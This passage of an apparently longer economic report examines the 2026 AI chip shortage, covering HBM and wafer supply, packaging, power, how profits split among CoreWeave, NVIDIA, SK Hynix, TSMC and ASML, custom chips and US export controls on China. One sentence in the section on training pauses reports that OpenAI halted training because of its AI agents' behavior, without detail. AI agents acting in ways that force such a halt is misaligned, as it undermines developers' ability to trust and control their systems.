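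SK Hynix blames the shortage on the difficulty of the newest manufacturing processes and the time it takes to build plants. On its October call, it expected the DRAM market to grow by only about 25% in 2027 because supply would not allow more, as reported in Korean by 조 (2026), in *[컨콜] SK하이닉스 "메모리 공급 부족 2030년까지 지속 전망*. The company broke ground on a plant in Indiana in late August 2026 and expects it to make the state an important American source of HBM by 2030, according to 东方财富网's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026). That is three to four years, even though the company already knows how to make the product. It does not lack money, since it planned to invest at least 40 trillion won in 2026 and earned twice that in operating profit in the third quarter alone.

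AI buyers could instead take memory from buyers of phones and PCs, but this would yield relatively little HBM. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that this will approach four times with the next version, HBM4. If consumers bought 25% fewer devices, they would free about 7% of the world's DRAM, which equals nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand in bits. The same wafers would produce only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM, or 20–27% of that demand. Chiam and colleagues think a 10–15% fall in consumer purchases is more likely. By the same arithmetic, a 10% fall would yield about 8–11% of HBM demand.

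Each new AI processor also needs more memory than the one before. NVIDIA's Rubin carries 50% more HBM than the original Blackwell, and Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra to carry about four times as much as Rubin. In early 2026, ordinary DRAM was so expensive that it earned manufacturers about as much as HBM or more, so they had little reason to switch wafers to HBM until AI companies offered higher prices.

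### Packaging, lasers and circuit boards

Advanced packaging was one of the main bottlenecks earlier in the AI boom. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues described it as tight but easing. TSMC was sizing its packaging lines to match the number of N3 wafers it could make, since extra lines would have sat idle. Customers can also have their chips packaged elsewhere, while finding another source for the most advanced wafers is much harder. NVIDIA has used the American firm Amkor, and Google and Amazon have begun to use Intel's alternative to CoWoS, TSMC's packaging technology.

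The shortage had only partly eased by July, when Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, found that packaging capacity was still tight and orders were spilling over to other firms. In December, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) reported that pressure on both wafers and packaging was expected through 2027 and 2028.

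Much simpler parts also ran short. Data centres use lasers to send data between servers through optical fibre, and the chips sit on printed circuit boards. Natarajan Ramachandran, a product marketing director at Broadcom, told reporters in 2026 that lasers were scarce even though several companies make them. He called circuit boards an unexpected bottleneck and said that Taiwanese and Chinese makers were at their limits and delivery times were getting longer (Jacobs, 2026, *Broadcom sounds the alarm as chip demand is pushing TSMC*). Some customers were signing supply agreements for three to four years.

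Neither product depends on a single manufacturer or a five-year development programme, so these shortages should be easier to end than the wafer shortage. Yet EconoTimes still listed both as limits in December. Like TSMC, circuit board makers have reason not to build capacity for a boom that might end.

### Power

Of all the links, power has the least consistent evidence. Chiam and colleagues wrote that data-centre power had been a constraint in earlier years, but judged that silicon had become the bigger one by March 2026. Seven months later, Ganglani reported that investors feared a slowdown in AI spending because of continued bottlenecks in data-centre construction. TSMC did not want to build fabs for chips that data centres could not power, so it sent its own teams to American sites to check construction and electricity supply. Wei reported good feedback in October, but he was also explaining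 to investors why his record spending was safe.

The world's AI computing capacity needed more than 10 gigawatts of power by the start of 2026, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, while their computing power rose from the equivalent of about 103,000 NVIDIA H100 chips to 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Computing power per gigawatt therefore rose by a factor of about 1.3 each year. If the world's AI compute triples in 2026 and efficiency improves at that rate, it will need about 2.3 times as much electricity, or another 13 gigawatts, by the end of the year.

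The time needed to get power varies by site, because some sites have a spare grid connection while others need a new line and a new power station. A developer with money can rent a building that already has electricity, as Anthropic did when it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. That gave Anthropic compute quickly but added none to the world's total.

### How much reallocation can add

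Before any new fab opens, AI companies can get more chips by outbidding other customers of existing fabs. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI chips, including the accompanying central processors and network chips, take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027.

Suppose TSMC makes 100 wafers each year and 60 go to AI in the first year. If 86 go to AI in the second, AI companies get 86 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.4 times as many wafers. If all 100 do, they get 100 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.7 times as many, and after that there are no other customers' wafers left to take.

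Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reports Epoch AI's estimate that world AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year. If that continues, using every N3 wafer for AI processors would supply about five months of growth. The next table shows how much would have to come from new capacity and better chips to sustain that rate if all AI processors were made on N3.

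| Year | AI share of N3 wafers | Growth from displacing other buyers | Growth needed from new capacity and better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 86% | 1.4-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 2028 | 100% | 1.2-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 2029 | 100% | None | 3.3-fold |

Not all AI processors are made on N3. In 2026 NVIDIA still ships more Blackwell chips, made on an older process, than Rubin chips. TSMC's newer 2-nanometre process, N2, will also meet some of the demand, and the company expects to more than double its yearly N2 capacity in 2027. Phone makers are moving to N2 as well, so AI companies could later take capacity from them there too. But each such shift has the same kind of limit, and none increases the total number of wafers.

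New manufacturing processes add relatively little computing power by themselves. TSMC says A14 will fit nearly 20% more circuitry than N2 into the same area and run 10–15% faster at the same power. Multiplying these gains gives at most about 1.4 times as much computing per wafer, and A14 enters volume production roughly three years after N2. The rest of the growth has to come from more wafers and better processor designs.

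Displacement is also slower in practice than in the example. Phone makers were due to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving 5% of these to AI would yield about 100,000 more Rubin processors, and moving 25% about 700,000. Since phones and other non-AI chips together take about 40% of N3 output, moving 25% of the phone wafers would raise AI's supply of N3 wafers by at most about 17%. The additional processors would also need memory and packaging.

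Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a kingmaker and find that it gives AI buyers clear priority, because their chips are larger and more expensive and their orders are growing. TSMC told analysts that it does not "pick-and-choose or play favorites" among its customers, but its sales are consistent with that finding. Phones fell from 26% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 21% in the third, while high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose from 61% to 68%.

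### Scarcity and the growth of installed compute

A shortage means buyers want more than sellers can deliver at the current price, but supply may still be growing very fast. For example, the supply of compute can triple in a year and still leave a severe shortage if demand grows fivefold.

There is strong evidence that demand for AI chips exceeded supply in 2026. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chiam and colleagues found that rental prices rose even for chips almost two generations old. When they asked every specialist cloud company they knew for a small cluster, none had one free. They also thought that Anthropic would have sold more in February with more compute.

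Whether AI progress slowed depends first on how much compute developers had. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. It expected roughly similar growth in 2026. That projection combines growth of about 70% a year in spending and about 30% a year in computing power per dollar, so new sales grow about 2.2-fold a year.

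Developers train models on the whole stock of chips, and a shortage affects only what they can add to it. Sales of 13.3 million chips in 2025 raised the stock from about 6.7 million to 20 million. The table starts from 20 million and ignores chips that wear out.

| Yearly sales after 2025 | Growth of the stock in 2026 | Growth of the stock in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the 2025 level | 1.7-fold | 1.4-fold |
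| Grow 2.2-fold a year | 2.5-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Grow 2.7-fold a year, as in 2025 | 2.8-fold | 2.7-fold |

Even if chipmakers had sold no more in 2026 than in 2025, the world's AI compute would have grown by two thirds. The difference between the last two rows is a fairly serious disappointment for buyers, but it changes growth in 2026 by only about a tenth.

The leading developers' computing power grew faster than the world's because they took a larger share of the total. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers used less than half. The leaders could therefore keep growing by taking compute from smaller AI companies and other users, much as AI chips displaced phone chips at TSMC. The shortage affected researchers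 who couldn't rent a small cluster much more than companies with record-setting models.

### Whether capability slowed

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models improved at about the usual pace through the first nine months of the shortage, up to September 2026. Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025, and its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra* gave OpenAI's new flagship model 167, a gain of about 16 points a year. A separate Epoch AI data insight that month put the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

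This is good evidence against a sudden stall but weak evidence against a moderate slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points to the index. If a 1% increase in compute adds as much, cutting a developer's compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year would lower the index's yearly gain by about 6.5 × ln 2 ≈ 4.5 points. Over six months the loss would be a little more than 2 points, and the latest yearly gain already differs from the trend by nearly that much. A serious chip shortage could therefore have started in the spring without visibly affecting the index by September.

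The 2026 chip shortage would probably not have affected models released by early September of that year. Epoch AI allows three to six months between the sale of a chip and its first use in a data centre, and Forethought estimates that training a leading model takes about three months. A chip sold in January 2026 could therefore hardly have contributed to a finished model before July. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September, must have relied mostly on chips sold in 2025 or earlier. Both Chiam and colleagues and SK Hynix expect supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, so any effect on capability should show up in models released in 2027 and 2028.

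Better software is another possible reason for the steady trend. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer whose compute stopped growing would still have about three times as much effective compute a year later, provided that the improvements didn't depend on more chips. The index can't separate the two sources because it scores finished models. Scarcity may also have encouraged developers to make their software more efficient, but the steady trend isn't evidence that it did.

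The chip shortage may have slowed AI progress even though the trend did not change. AI systems did more of the research at AI companies in 2026 than in 2024, which should have sped up progress if the software loop is as strong as its proponents think. Scarce chips may have cancelled out that acceleration, or automated research may have added too little to cause one. The index data cannot distinguish these explanations because they don't show how fast AI would have improved with plentiful chips.

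### When the slack runs out

The leading developers' compute can't grow faster than the world's AI compute indefinitely. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. They hold 40% after about two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as chipmakers and data-centre builders expand supply. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its yearly spending, which was approaching $1 trillion in 2026.

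Supply may grow less than threefold a year. Ahn Hyun, SK Hynix's head of development, predicted that the performance of the world's AI infrastructure would grow about 20-fold by 2030 (The Korea Times, *SK hynix projects AI infrastructure performance to grow 20-fold by 2030*, 2026). That is about 2.1-fold a year over four years, though he did not define the measure precisely. Growth of 3 to 3.3-fold a year would give an 80- to 120-fold increase over the same period. If the world's compute grew 2.1-fold a year while OpenAI's and Anthropic's kept growing fourfold, their 20% share would reach 100% in two and a half years, around the middle of 2028, so they would have to slow down before then.

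Epoch AI expects the chip shortage to slow the growth of compute but not to stop AI progress. The stock of chips keeps growing for years even if spending stays constant, newer chips do more computation per dollar, and researchers can keep improving models with the compute they have. How much the shortage would slow capability growth depends on how well cognitive work can substitute for chips, which remains very uncertain given the measurements so far.

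### The training pauses

Some developers also held back for reasons unrelated to chips. OpenAI paused part of its latest models' reinforcement-learning training for two weeks in the summer over safety, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In September it paused training of its latest models again because of its AI agents' behavior, according to the Associated Press. These pauses came too late to affect the index much up to September, but they will affect later scores.

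Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told the news agency AFP that chipmakers would "feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers slowed their spending, whether because of funding or because laboratories were developing new models more slowly, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). A long pause in model development could therefore ease the shortage and slow AI progress at the same time, and anyone who looked only at those two trends might conclude that chips had never limited AI progress.

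Rental prices for AI chips could help distinguish the causes of a slowdown. If capability growth slows in 2027 while rental prices keep rising, scarce hardware is a plausible cause. If prices fall as growth slows, developers are probably choosing to buy or use less. Comparing companies would also help, since a safety pause affects the company that makes it, while a wafer shortage affects all of them, though it affects the largest customers last.

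## Where the money and the know-how go

An AI developer that buys its compute sends money to a long chain of suppliers. Hanson thought such purchases would spread the gains from a new technology. Company accounts for the autumn of 2026 show fairly well how much each supplier keeps. They show less about how knowledge spreads, so the evidence for that comes from individual projects and contracts.

### Following 100 dollars

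Suppose an AI lab pays $100 to rent NVIDIA chips from CoreWeave, a "neocloud" (a young company that specialises in renting out AI hardware). We can divide the $100 in the same proportions as the $3.66 billion in revenue that CoreWeave (2026) reported for July to September.

About $38 of the lab's $100 covers running costs such as electricity, rent and cash wages. Another $51 is depreciation, the accounting charge for chips and other equipment wearing out. Roughly $5 covers items CoreWeave leaves out of its adjusted figures, mainly staff pay in shares. That leaves an operating profit of $6, but $23 in interest and some smaller items turn it into a loss of $19. CoreWeave's investors are in effect adding that $19 to what the lab pays.

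Following the money further takes some assumptions:

- NVIDIA receives $40 of the $51, and the rest pays for other equipment. The firms that assemble the servers take no margin.
- Each supplier earns its average margin for the latest quarter, although CoreWeave bought many of these chips earlier.
- Memory makes up 45% of NVIDIA's production costs, TSMC's wafers and packaging 30%, and everything else 25%. NVIDIA doesn't publish this split, so it is a guess, guided by Epoch AI's estimate that memory is the largest component cost.
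- TSMC spends 30% of its revenue on plant and equipment, in line with the $13.84 billion for the quarter in Dünya's *TSMC kârda rekor kırdı*. SK Hynix spends about 10%, and ASML receives a quarter of what both of them spend.

The margins come from NVIDIA's results for the quarter to 25 October, SK hynix's (2026) results for July to September, ANI's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026) and RTTNews' *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026).

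| Company | Receives | Operating margin | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $100 | 6% | $6, before $23 of interest |
| NVIDIA | $40 | 67% | $26.80 |
| SK Hynix | $4.50 | 80% | $3.60 |
| TSMC | $3 | 59% | $1.80 |
| ASML | $0.33 | 44% | $0.15 |

NVIDIA earns more than four fifths of the hardware companies' combined profit. Its gross margin is 74.8%, so it spends only about $10 to produce what it sells for $40, and the companies further up the supply chain share that $10.

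The guessed split of NVIDIA's costs matters little. If memory were 60% of them and TSMC 20%, SK Hynix would make $4.80 and TSMC $1.20, and NVIDIA's profit would be the same. The guess about depreciation matters more, since NVIDIA would make only $20 if it received $30 instead of $40. Using the latest margins also favors SK Hynix. At its margin of a year earlier, 47%, it would make $2.10 on its $4.50.

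The choice of CoreWeave probably distorts the first step most. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can borrow more cheaply, and Google rents out chips of its own design, so they would keep more of a lab's $100.

The example also leaves out most of the money now reaching suppliers. CoreWeave expects 2026 revenue of $13.0–13.3 billion and capital spending of $37–39 billion, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). That is nearly three dollars spent on equipment and buildings for every dollar of revenue. The company funds this spending with loans, customer deposits and help from hardware partners. NVIDIA's current profits depend heavily on people who expect AI to earn much more later.

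### Who keeps the profit

NVIDIA's data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter, up 110% in a year. The next table compares whole companies' results, including their business outside AI. SK Hynix's operating profit was 83.3 trillion won, which Nam (2026) converts to $62.8 billion in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*.

| Company | Quarterly revenue | Growth in a year | Operating profit |
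|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $115.8 billion | 103% | $77.5 billion |
| SK Hynix | about $79 billion | 328% | $62.8 billion |
| TSMC | $46.7 billion | 51% | $27.4 billion |
| ASML | €11.7 billion | 55% | €5.2 billion |
| CoreWeave | $3.7 billion | 168% | $0.2 billion |

SK Hynix makes about a seventh as much as NVIDIA in the $100 example, but about four fifths as much in the companies' accounts. This is mainly because SK Hynix also sells memory for ordinary servers and consumer devices, and the shortage created by AI demand lets memory makers charge more for that memory too.

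Much of the profit goes to shareholders. NVIDIA paid them $28.1 billion in the quarter through dividends and share repurchases, about 43% of its net income. SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won for 2026, or $75 billion according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). That is up to two and a half times its planned investment for the year. But some of the payout comes from its stake in the Japanese memory maker Kioxia, and it expects to invest considerably more in 2027.

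The available figures suggest that workers get a much smaller share. NVIDIA's operating expenses, which include the pay of its engineers, sales staff and managers, were $9.2 billion. Even if all of that were pay, it would be 8% of revenue, or about $3 of the $40 in the example. SK Hynix set aside about 10 trillion won of repurchased shares for its employees, equal to 12% of the quarter's operating profit. That is a lot of money for its staff, but the company employs few people.

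Governments collect tax on these profits. TSMC's net income was NT$148 billion, or about $4.6 billion, lower than its income before tax, which implies a tax rate of about 16%. In the example, the tax comes to 30 cents of the $3 that TSMC receives. The same method doesn't work for SK Hynix. Its net profit was well above its operating profit in the second quarter and less than half of it in the third, so investment gains and losses must have been much larger than the tax bill.

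Pension funds and small savers own shares in these companies, so ownership is wider than the number of firms suggests. But shareholdings are very unequal, and most of the people who now pay more because of the shortage are neither among these savers nor on the companies' staff.

### Buyers who pay more

SK Hynix's revenue grew 4.3-fold in a year, and the company says prices of its main products rose. If it shipped 30% more memory than a year earlier, which would be fast growth for an industry short of plants, its average price rose about 3.3-fold. Part of that rise reflects a shift towards expensive HBM, so the price of ordinary memory may have risen less.

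A rise in memory prices makes cheap devices proportionally more expensive than costly ones. For example, if the price of memory triples and makers pass on the cost, a hypothetical $600 phone containing $40 of memory would go up by 13%, and a hypothetical $150 phone containing $20 of memory would go up by 27%. Some buyers will go without, and Chiam and colleagues expected purchases of consumer devices to fall by 10–15%.

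Phones fell from 30% of TSMC's revenue to 21% in a year, while high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose from 57% to 68%, according to Dünya. Combined with ANI's revenue figures, these shares imply that phone makers paid TSMC about 6% more than a year earlier, while buyers of high-performance chips paid about 80% more and accounted for about nine tenths of TSMC's growth. If TSMC raised its wafer prices by more than 6%, phone makers got fewer wafers than the year before, even though they paid more in total.

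People who rent AI chips have paid more too. According to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026), CoreWeave raised all its prices by 25% in July and by another 10% before October, so a new customer paid about 38% more than in June. CoreWeave also said that rents for two older generations of NVIDIA chips had risen by 30–50% in one quarter. A lab with a long contract avoids most of these increases, but a university group or start-up that rents by the month doesn't.

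NVIDIA has so far absorbed the higher cost of components and honoured the prices of existing orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). It expects this to push its gross margin down to 71–72% in the next quarter, and it plans to revise its prices in the financial year that ends in January 2028. Part of NVIDIA's profit has therefore moved to its suppliers, and NVIDIA intends to recover some of it from its customers.

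People with no connection to AI can end up paying for the electricity it uses. PJM, which runs the power grid in thirteen American states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to make sure enough power stations will be available. For the year that began in June 2025, the auction price rose from $29 to $270 per megawatt-day. The grid's independent market monitor estimated that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the bill, which households and businesses across the region share. Not all of these data centres run AI, and old power stations in the region were also closing, so AI caused only part of the increase.

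### What AI gives the chipmakers

Hall assumed that chipmakers would improve as fast as an AI because they would use the same AIs. Chipmakers do use AI, and the published gains are large in a few narrow tasks.

One such task is preparing the masks that carry a chip's pattern. Light blurs at such small scales, so engineers have to calculate a distorted pattern that will print correctly, which takes an enormous amount of computing. NVIDIA developed software called cuLitho to run this calculation on its own chips, and TSMC and Synopsys adopted it. In March 2024 NVIDIA said that 350 of its H100 systems could replace 40,000 conventional ones, and that adding generative AI had doubled the speed again. These are the seller's own figures, and they apply only to the calculation. TSMC still needs as many machines and as much cleanroom space to print the wafers.

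The evidence on chip design is more contested. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months, and that Google had used it for one of its own AI processors. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego later tried to reproduce the result and found that older methods often did as well or better. Google replied that the San Diego team had skipped a training stage that the system depends on.

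AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is a clearer example of AI improving its own hardware and software. It uses language models to propose changes to computer code and keeps those that score best in tests. It removed unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit, and Google included the change in the design of a future AI processor. It also made one important calculation 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. That gain is small, and this feedback loop runs inside a company that designs both the models and the chips.

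Knowledge also passes between separate companies. In 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, a French AI developer, and the two agreed to use Mistral's models in ASML's products and research. Gains from AI inside chip plants are harder to check, because chipmakers treat their yields (the share of chips that work) as trade secrets. Their disclosures about building new plants don't yet show that AI has made construction much faster.

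### Chips designed by their buyers

The $100 example shows why AI companies want their own chips. NVIDIA charges $40 for hardware that costs it about $10 to produce. Suppose a lab designed an equally good chip with Broadcom's help, and Broadcom charged $20 for a chip that also cost $10 to make. If the cloud company passed on the saving, the lab's bill would fall from $100 to $80. SK Hynix and TSMC would still receive the same amounts, so the lab would gain some of NVIDIA's profit but depend on the factories just as much.

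The saving would be smaller if the chip were slower than NVIDIA's, and the lab would have to pay a design team whether or not the chip succeeded. Large buyers still think it worthwhile. In October 2025 OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed chips by the end of 2029. That month Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's chips. Google owns part of Anthropic but also competes with it in AI models, so the deal gives a rival commercial access to Google's advances in hardware.

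On NVIDIA's November earnings call, an analyst asked whether it would accept lower margins to protect its market share against custom chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, avoided answering directly.

A buyer that designs its own chip also keeps what it learns. Suppose a lab's AI finds a way to make a processor 10% faster. If the lab gives the idea to NVIDIA, every rival can buy the improvement, but if it uses the idea in a custom chip, it keeps the advantage for as long as it can keep the idea secret. Broadcom's engineers can use the experience they gain to help other customers, although contracts limit what they may reveal.

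Taking over production would go much further, but Musk's TeraFab is still the only prominent attempt, and TSMC may end up running it.

### Shared suppliers and reserved capacity

A supplier with many customers spreads a hardware improvement among them quickly. NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin, earned nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, and the large cloud companies had it running within about a month. Cognition, which makes coding agents and is far smaller than Google, also got the system almost immediately, as CoreWeave's first production customer for it. CoreWeave reports that Cognition processed 4.8 times as much text on it as on an earlier NVIDIA system, but one customer's result in a supplier's press release is weak evidence of the typical gain.

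NVIDIA's sales figures show a similar pattern. Tom's Hardware puts sales to the largest cloud companies at $60.1 billion, up 71% in a year, and sales to smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses at $47.5 billion, up 195%. But the second group includes companies such as CoreWeave, which rents chips to OpenAI, so some of the apparent spread is demand from the leading labs.

TSMC spreads manufacturing knowledge in a similar way. It learned to make 3-nanometre wafers largely on phone chips, and every AI chip designer that later moved to the process benefited from that experience. ASML's machines similarly make every leading chipmaker more capable. According to RTTNews, ASML says its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 won't fully meet demand, and some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

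Supply is so short that a company needs a place in the queue as well as money. NVIDIA's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters. Memory alone accounted for $160 billion in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*, and multi-year memory contracts caused most of the latest rise. NVIDIA expects $203 billion of the total to fall in its next financial year, which is more than TSMC's current annualized revenue.

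SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers, usually for five years, which cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Prices can move with the market, but only within an agreed range. Mediafax reports that customers have already reserved all the HBM and ordinary memory capacity SK Hynix has announced, up to 2029, and that demand for HBM is twice what the company can deliver. The two accounts may differ because some of the reservations are not yet long-term contracts.

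These agreements do little to stop one large company from catching up with another, since the biggest buyers all have them. They mostly hurt newcomers. A start-up with a better chip design in 2027 might be unable to buy memory before 2030.

NVIDIA uses its profits to help customers buy its products, which spreads compute to more firms but also makes more of them depend on NVIDIA. It has $32 billion of agreements that guarantee neoclouds a minimum income in exchange for a share of the rent above it. These agreements help small cloud companies get hardware that they might not otherwise be able to finance. Daniel Newman, who heads the research firm Futurum, says in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’* that the financing also creates large customers with no wish to develop competing chips.

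NVIDIA has also guaranteed part of the financing for a data-centre campus in Ohio. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) describes nine buildings with a total capacity of 4.25 gigawatts, which OpenAI will lease for 20 years. With some exceptions, they will contain only NVIDIA's hardware. Each guarantee takes effect when a building is ready, starting in NVIDIA's 2029 financial year. The most NVIDIA could have to pay is $105 billion, and this amount falls as OpenAI pays its rent. NVIDIA has paid nothing on its guarantees so far, and it has secured a customer for its chips into the late 2040s.

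In other deals, suppliers and labs have exchanged shares for orders. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs AMD's chips and as AMD's share price rises. A month later NVIDIA agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft on NVIDIA hardware. The supplier and the lab share the gains from such deals. If AI spending falls, they also share the losses, because the supplier loses orders while its investment loses value.

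### Growing together, unevenly

Hanson was right that AI companies would grow together with their suppliers. Every supplier in the $100 example increased its revenue by at least half in a year, and no leading lab could have grown without enriching its suppliers. He was also right that a firm that buys its inputs has trouble keeping every advance to itself, because a better NVIDIA chip soon reaches the firm's competitors too.

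But the "society" that these purchases directly enrich is mostly a few companies, their shareholders and their well-paid staff. The companies can charge so much because buyers have few alternatives. Hanson described gains from trade in which customers get cheaper and better goods. Buyers of AI compute do get better chips, but phone buyers pay more for memory and some households pay more for electricity. The evidence from 2026 therefore fits concentrated gains better than broadly shared growth, although the gains are concentrated among suppliers at least as much as among AI labs.

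Suppliers' share of the gain could shrink. An 80% margin gives every memory maker a strong reason to expand, and a 75% margin gives NVIDIA's largest customers a strong reason to design their own chips. Memory shortages have often ended in gluts and falling prices, and another glut would pass more of the gain to buyers. But new plants take years to build, and long contracts and guarantees give today's suppliers some protection in the meantime.

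## What US chip restrictions on China show

The AI labs that enriched NVIDIA and SK Hynix in 2026 could get chips by paying more or waiting longer. Chinese developers often couldn't get the best chips at any price, because the United States had banned their sale to China. Their experience is the closest thing to a test of what happens when an AI developer loses its suppliers. By late 2026 their models were only months behind the American leaders, although China's chip factories were years behind TSMC. But Chinese labs still used some banned chips, which explains part of their progress.

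### The rules and the chips that arrived

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Dutch government, under American pressure, withholds the licence ASML needs to ship an EUV machine to China |
| October 2022 | The US restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and limits the help Americans may give to advanced Chinese fabs |
| October 2023 | The US adds chips such as NVIDIA's H800, an H100 with slower links that the company had designed to comply with the earlier limits |
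| December 2024 | The US restricts HBM, and China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
| January 2026 | The US begins to consider licences for NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips case by case |
| November 2026 | The US restricts data centres anywhere in the world from renting large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies |

The H200 belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell and Rubin. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the licences limited exports to China to half the quantity sold to American customers and required an independent US laboratory to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the US.

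The Commerce Department approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million AI chips that companies asked to send to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and include 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Because an H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, the approved chips would have equalled about half of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, and the requested chips about twice OpenAI's total.

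Few of the AI chips that the US approved for China reached the mainland. Nobody had received any by May, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). By July more buyers had licenses, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). China approved its first imports in August, but each company had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to the Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

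NVIDIA recorded $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. If those sales covered 600,000 chips, the average price would be $4,000, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either NVIDIA had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sold, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high. In November the company said it had stopped shipping these chips to China.

The American ban doesn't explain the whole shortage in 2026, because Beijing caused part of it. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused H200 deliveries before NVIDIA stopped shipping the chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The government wanted its companies to buy domestic processors, even if that meant having less computing power.

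### Models a few months behind

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models overall by about four months. Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. The UK government's AI Security Institute put two Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind the leaders on tests of skill at attacking computer systems. These lags measure how long a follower takes to match a leader's earlier score.

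The measured gap between US and Chinese models depends on the test. Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, and a benchmark that the leaders have nearly mastered can't show how far ahead they are. The cyber result doesn't rely on general benchmarks, but it covers only one skill and two models. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, so the gap between each side's best systems may be wider than the gap between released ones. OpenAI's safety pauses, however, could have narrowed the gap without any improvement in China.

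### Factories several years behind

SMIC, China's largest foundry, has no EUV machines. It prints its finest patterns with older deep-ultraviolet machines by exposing the same layer several times, which takes more steps and produces more defective chips. SMIC's main customer for AI processors is Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the leading Chinese alternative to NVIDIA's. For memory, China's best hope is CXMT, which makes ordinary DRAM and is moving into HBM.

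| Product | First volume production by the leader | China | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-nanometre processors | TSMC, 2018 | SMIC, in a Huawei phone, 2023 | 5 years |
| 5-nanometre-class processors | TSMC, 2020 | SMIC, in a Huawei phone, late 2025 | 5 years |
| HBM3 memory | SK Hynix, 2022 | CXMT, planned for 2026 | At least 4 years |
| Chips printed with EUV light | TSMC and Samsung, using ASML's machines, 2019 | Official target 2028 | At least 9 years |

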